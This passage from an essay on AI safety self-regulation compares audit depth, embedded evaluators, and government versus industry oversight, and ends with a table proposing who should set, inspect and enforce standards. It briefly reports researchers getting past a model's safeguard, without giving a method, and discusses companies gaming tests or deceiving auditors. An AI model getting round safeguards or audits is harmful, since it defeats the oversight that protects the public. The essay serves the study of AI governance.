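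### Evaluators who stay

Audits also differ in how much the auditor sees. A proposed scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" runs from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a signatory could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor for the least demanding one.

An auditor can also focus on whether a company followed its own safety framework. At a minimum, this means reading internal records, interviewing staff and reporting privately to the board. In a more thorough review, the auditor would also inspect systems, repeat some tests and publish a summary. A private report might be enough for a conscientious board, but rivals wouldn't learn from it whether the company complied.

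In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. Evaluators who work in the building can see how staff respond to a dangerous result on an ordinary day. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, for example, engineers who worked night shifts found sleeping operators whom visiting reviewers had missed.

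Evaluators who spend years with a company's staff may come to share the staff's view of which rules matter. A company that dislikes a report could also withdraw the evaluators' invitation unless a contract or law prevents it. Evaluators should therefore rotate, and someone other than the company should decide who replaces them.

### Should the government be in charge?

There is a good argument that self-regulation gives better access to expertise. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for AI companies, and Thomas points out that an industry-funded body can pay them market salaries, while a government agency usually can't. An industry body can also revise a test in weeks. The SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives and consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk that members will capture it.

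Governments can also misuse their power or use it clumsily. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary placed both under export controls because researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable the models worldwide overnight and restored them two weeks later, after a negotiation with no rules or protocol. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same things. An independent body with published tests might have handled the flaw more predictably, though the government could still have acted. Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

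Economic theory also offers some support for self-regulation. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* concludes that inefficient government regulation occurs more often than inefficient self-regulation, and that self-regulation compares better when politics is populist or polarised. This result is about efficiency in general and doesn't settle what to do about rare disasters whose victims have no say in the self-regulator.

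The critics are more persuasive on enforcement. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Sanders expects the companies to be too easy on themselves, while Gomez expects them to be too hard on smaller rivals. A self-regulator could do both, for example by requiring expensive paperwork that large companies can easily afford but that does little for safety. Public comment and a government veto over the rules would help with either problem.

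### Dividing the work

Peers know which tests are out of date and where an engineer in a hurry would cut corners. Outsiders have less to gain from embarrassing one company or from keeping quiet about problems across the industry, and only a government can compel a company to take part. Evidence from other industries favours using both, with peers doing the reviews and outsiders controlling their incentives.

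| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest tests and warn how companies might cheat on them | Engineers from the AI companies | They know the newest models best |
| Approve the standard | A board with an independent majority, subject to a government veto | Companies might agree on an easy test |
| Inspect records and systems | Independent evaluators, with some engineers on loan from rivals | The evaluators can stay all year, and the engineers know where to look |
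| Choose, pay and re-check the reviewers | A public body or an independent trustee | Gujarat's auditors were more honest when the plants didn't choose or pay them |
| Impose serious penalties | A regulator, or a self-regulator that it supervises | A voluntary group can't make a company pay or stop it from leaving |

American accounting moved towards this arrangement when Congress put the PCAOB in charge of inspecting public companies' auditors. The nuclear industry has a version of it, in which INPO's peer reviewers work alongside a federal regulator with its own inspectors. Neither case proves that the same division of work would succeed in AI, where the standards are vaguer and qualified outsiders are scarcer. But both industries kept their experts involved without giving them the final decision.

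The six signatories could adopt part of this without waiting for Congress. They could pay their audit fees into a common fund, let an independent trustee assign the auditors, and have a second firm repeat some of the checks. If each audit cost $5 million and repeating a fifth of the work added $1 million, the total would be $36 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size. But a company could still withdraw after a bad report. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and until then an American company that refuses an audit faces little legal risk.
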